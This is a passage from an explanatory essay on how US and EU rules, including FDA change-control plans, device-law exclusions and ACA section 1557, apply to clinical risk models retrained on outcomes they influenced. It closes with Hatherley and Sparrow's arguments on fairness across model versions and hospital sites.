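- a description of the planned changes, such as a yearly refit, and their limits
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against criteria fixed in advance and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

The guidance also recommends paying attention to how well a device works for patients of different ages, sexes, races and levels of illness. This advice sets no maximum gap in performance between groups.

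A plan's value depends on how it tests updates. If it tests each one on recorded readmissions, a retrained model that rates patients as low risk because earlier help kept them out of the hospital would pass, and the maker would have permission to repeat the mistake every year.

In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow sympathise with critics of an earlier FDA proposal for such plans. The critics complained that the proposal gave little indication of how anyone would monitor performance in practice, and that it even suggested makers could do the monitoring themselves. Bilionis and colleagues note that few approved AI devices report any retraining after launch, so there may be little to monitor so far.

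### Allocation tools outside device law

Most care-management models probably never need a plan, because Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers software for administrative support of health facilities, including managing population health and analyzing past insurance claims to predict future use of care. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied appears to fit this description closely.

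Another exclusion covers software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the software. It does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals. A readmission score with five visible inputs could qualify, but an alarm for sudden deterioration is less likely to, because staff may not have time to review its basis before they act.

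These exclusions depend on what the software does and how clinicians use it, regardless of whether the model learns from its own decisions or whether places are scarce.

### The non-discrimination rule for decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies whether or not a tool is a device. It forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) added section 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software, and includes tools used to determine eligibility for certain care.

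Besides the general ban, section 92.210 gives hospitals two continuing duties. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected trait, and then to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. Neither duty applies to a model that leaves those traits out, although the ban still does. The identification duty is therefore a poor way to find biased models, since the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was racially biased without using race.

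Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology wrote that policy changes and a reorganisation at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had made future enforcement less clear. Two later events matter for the rule's current status:

- In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists those parts. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the notice confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.
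- In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever anyone intended. According to LeadingAge (2026), HHS issued the change without notice and comment, and it took effect immediately.

The July change leaves section 92.210 in place, but it could weaken the rule's effect on feedback loops. Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination, and a gap that opens through retraining is usually unintended. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent, but it is unclear whether the agency would now act on a racial gap that a hospital created by accident.

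### One hospital under each regime

The table applies these rules to the hospital that refits its model every January. It assumes that the hospital built the model itself.

| Question | AI Act, for a public hospital once the duties apply | US device law | Section 1557 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check the model? | The hospital | Probably nobody, because the software is probably exempt | The hospital |
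| How often? | Throughout the model's life, with no set interval | Never, if exempt | Continuously, with no set interval |
| For which groups? | Those that EU law protects from discrimination, with no list for testing | None, if exempt | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability |
| Would anyone notice contaminated labels? | Possibly, when the hospital examines its training data for bias | No | Probably not, because no duty covers labels |

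Even the European rules rely mostly on the hospital's own judgement. The EU AI Act lists some high-risk uses separately from regulated products, and of these, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. The US list leaves out income and housing, although the alerts in Toronto changed care most for homeless patients.

Checking by group also requires data on group membership, and European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and some other traits. The Omnibus now lets more organisations, including those that use a system someone else built, process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the change creates no obligation to look for bias. The safeguards include timely deletion of the data, which could make it harder to compare small groups across several versions of a model.

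The Commission could close much of this gap by using its 2027 guidance on monitoring plans to ask providers which training labels their system may have changed and how they would find out.

### Is it fair to change versions?

Even when an update is lawful, two patients with identical records can get different treatment because one came in before the update and the other after it. Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish this change over time from differences between copies of a model that learn at different sites. They do not think change over time is unfair in itself, because updates should improve care. They worry more about differences between sites, since one hospital's copy may develop worse biases than another's or stop improving.

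They also discuss whether patients need to consent again after a model is updated. Doctors do not normally tell patients which tools informed their advice, so an updated risk score would not usually require new consent. An adaptive system that helps deliver treatment, such as a surgical robot, might require it, because a patient who returns for a second operation could face risks that did not exist the first time, including biases that developed after launch.

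One reply is that medicine has always worked this way. Guidelines change, hospitals have different equipment and habits, and treating this year's patients better doesn't wrong last year's patients. Hatherley and Sparrow accept much of this, but argue that adaptive models may change too fast for clinicians to keep up.

For a model that changes once a year, the reason a patient's score changed matters more than the speed of the change. If new evidence shows that patients like this one are at lower risk than doctors believed, the January patient has no grounds to complain about losing a place. But if the score fell because the programme had protected similar patients, the January patient loses help because that help worked. The reply holds only if updates reflect better knowledge, and with a feedback loop they may not. Hatherley and Sparrow's view of change over time therefore seems too lenient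 for models that learn from their own effects.

The same problem can arise between sites. Suppose groups A and B from the phone-call example are patients at two hospitals, and each hospital refits its own copy of the model. Flagged patients at both hospitals are equally ill, but after one refit they score 24% at the first and 32% at the second. With a shared cut-off of 30%, only the second hospital's patients keep their calls.

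Hatherley and Sparrow discuss preventing such differences with federated learning, which trains one model across several sites without moving patients' records. They warn that a single model may serve minority groups badly. Federated learning also would not repair the labels here. A shared refit would treat the two hospitals' patients equally, like the single recalibration for both groups described earlier, but none of them would get a call.
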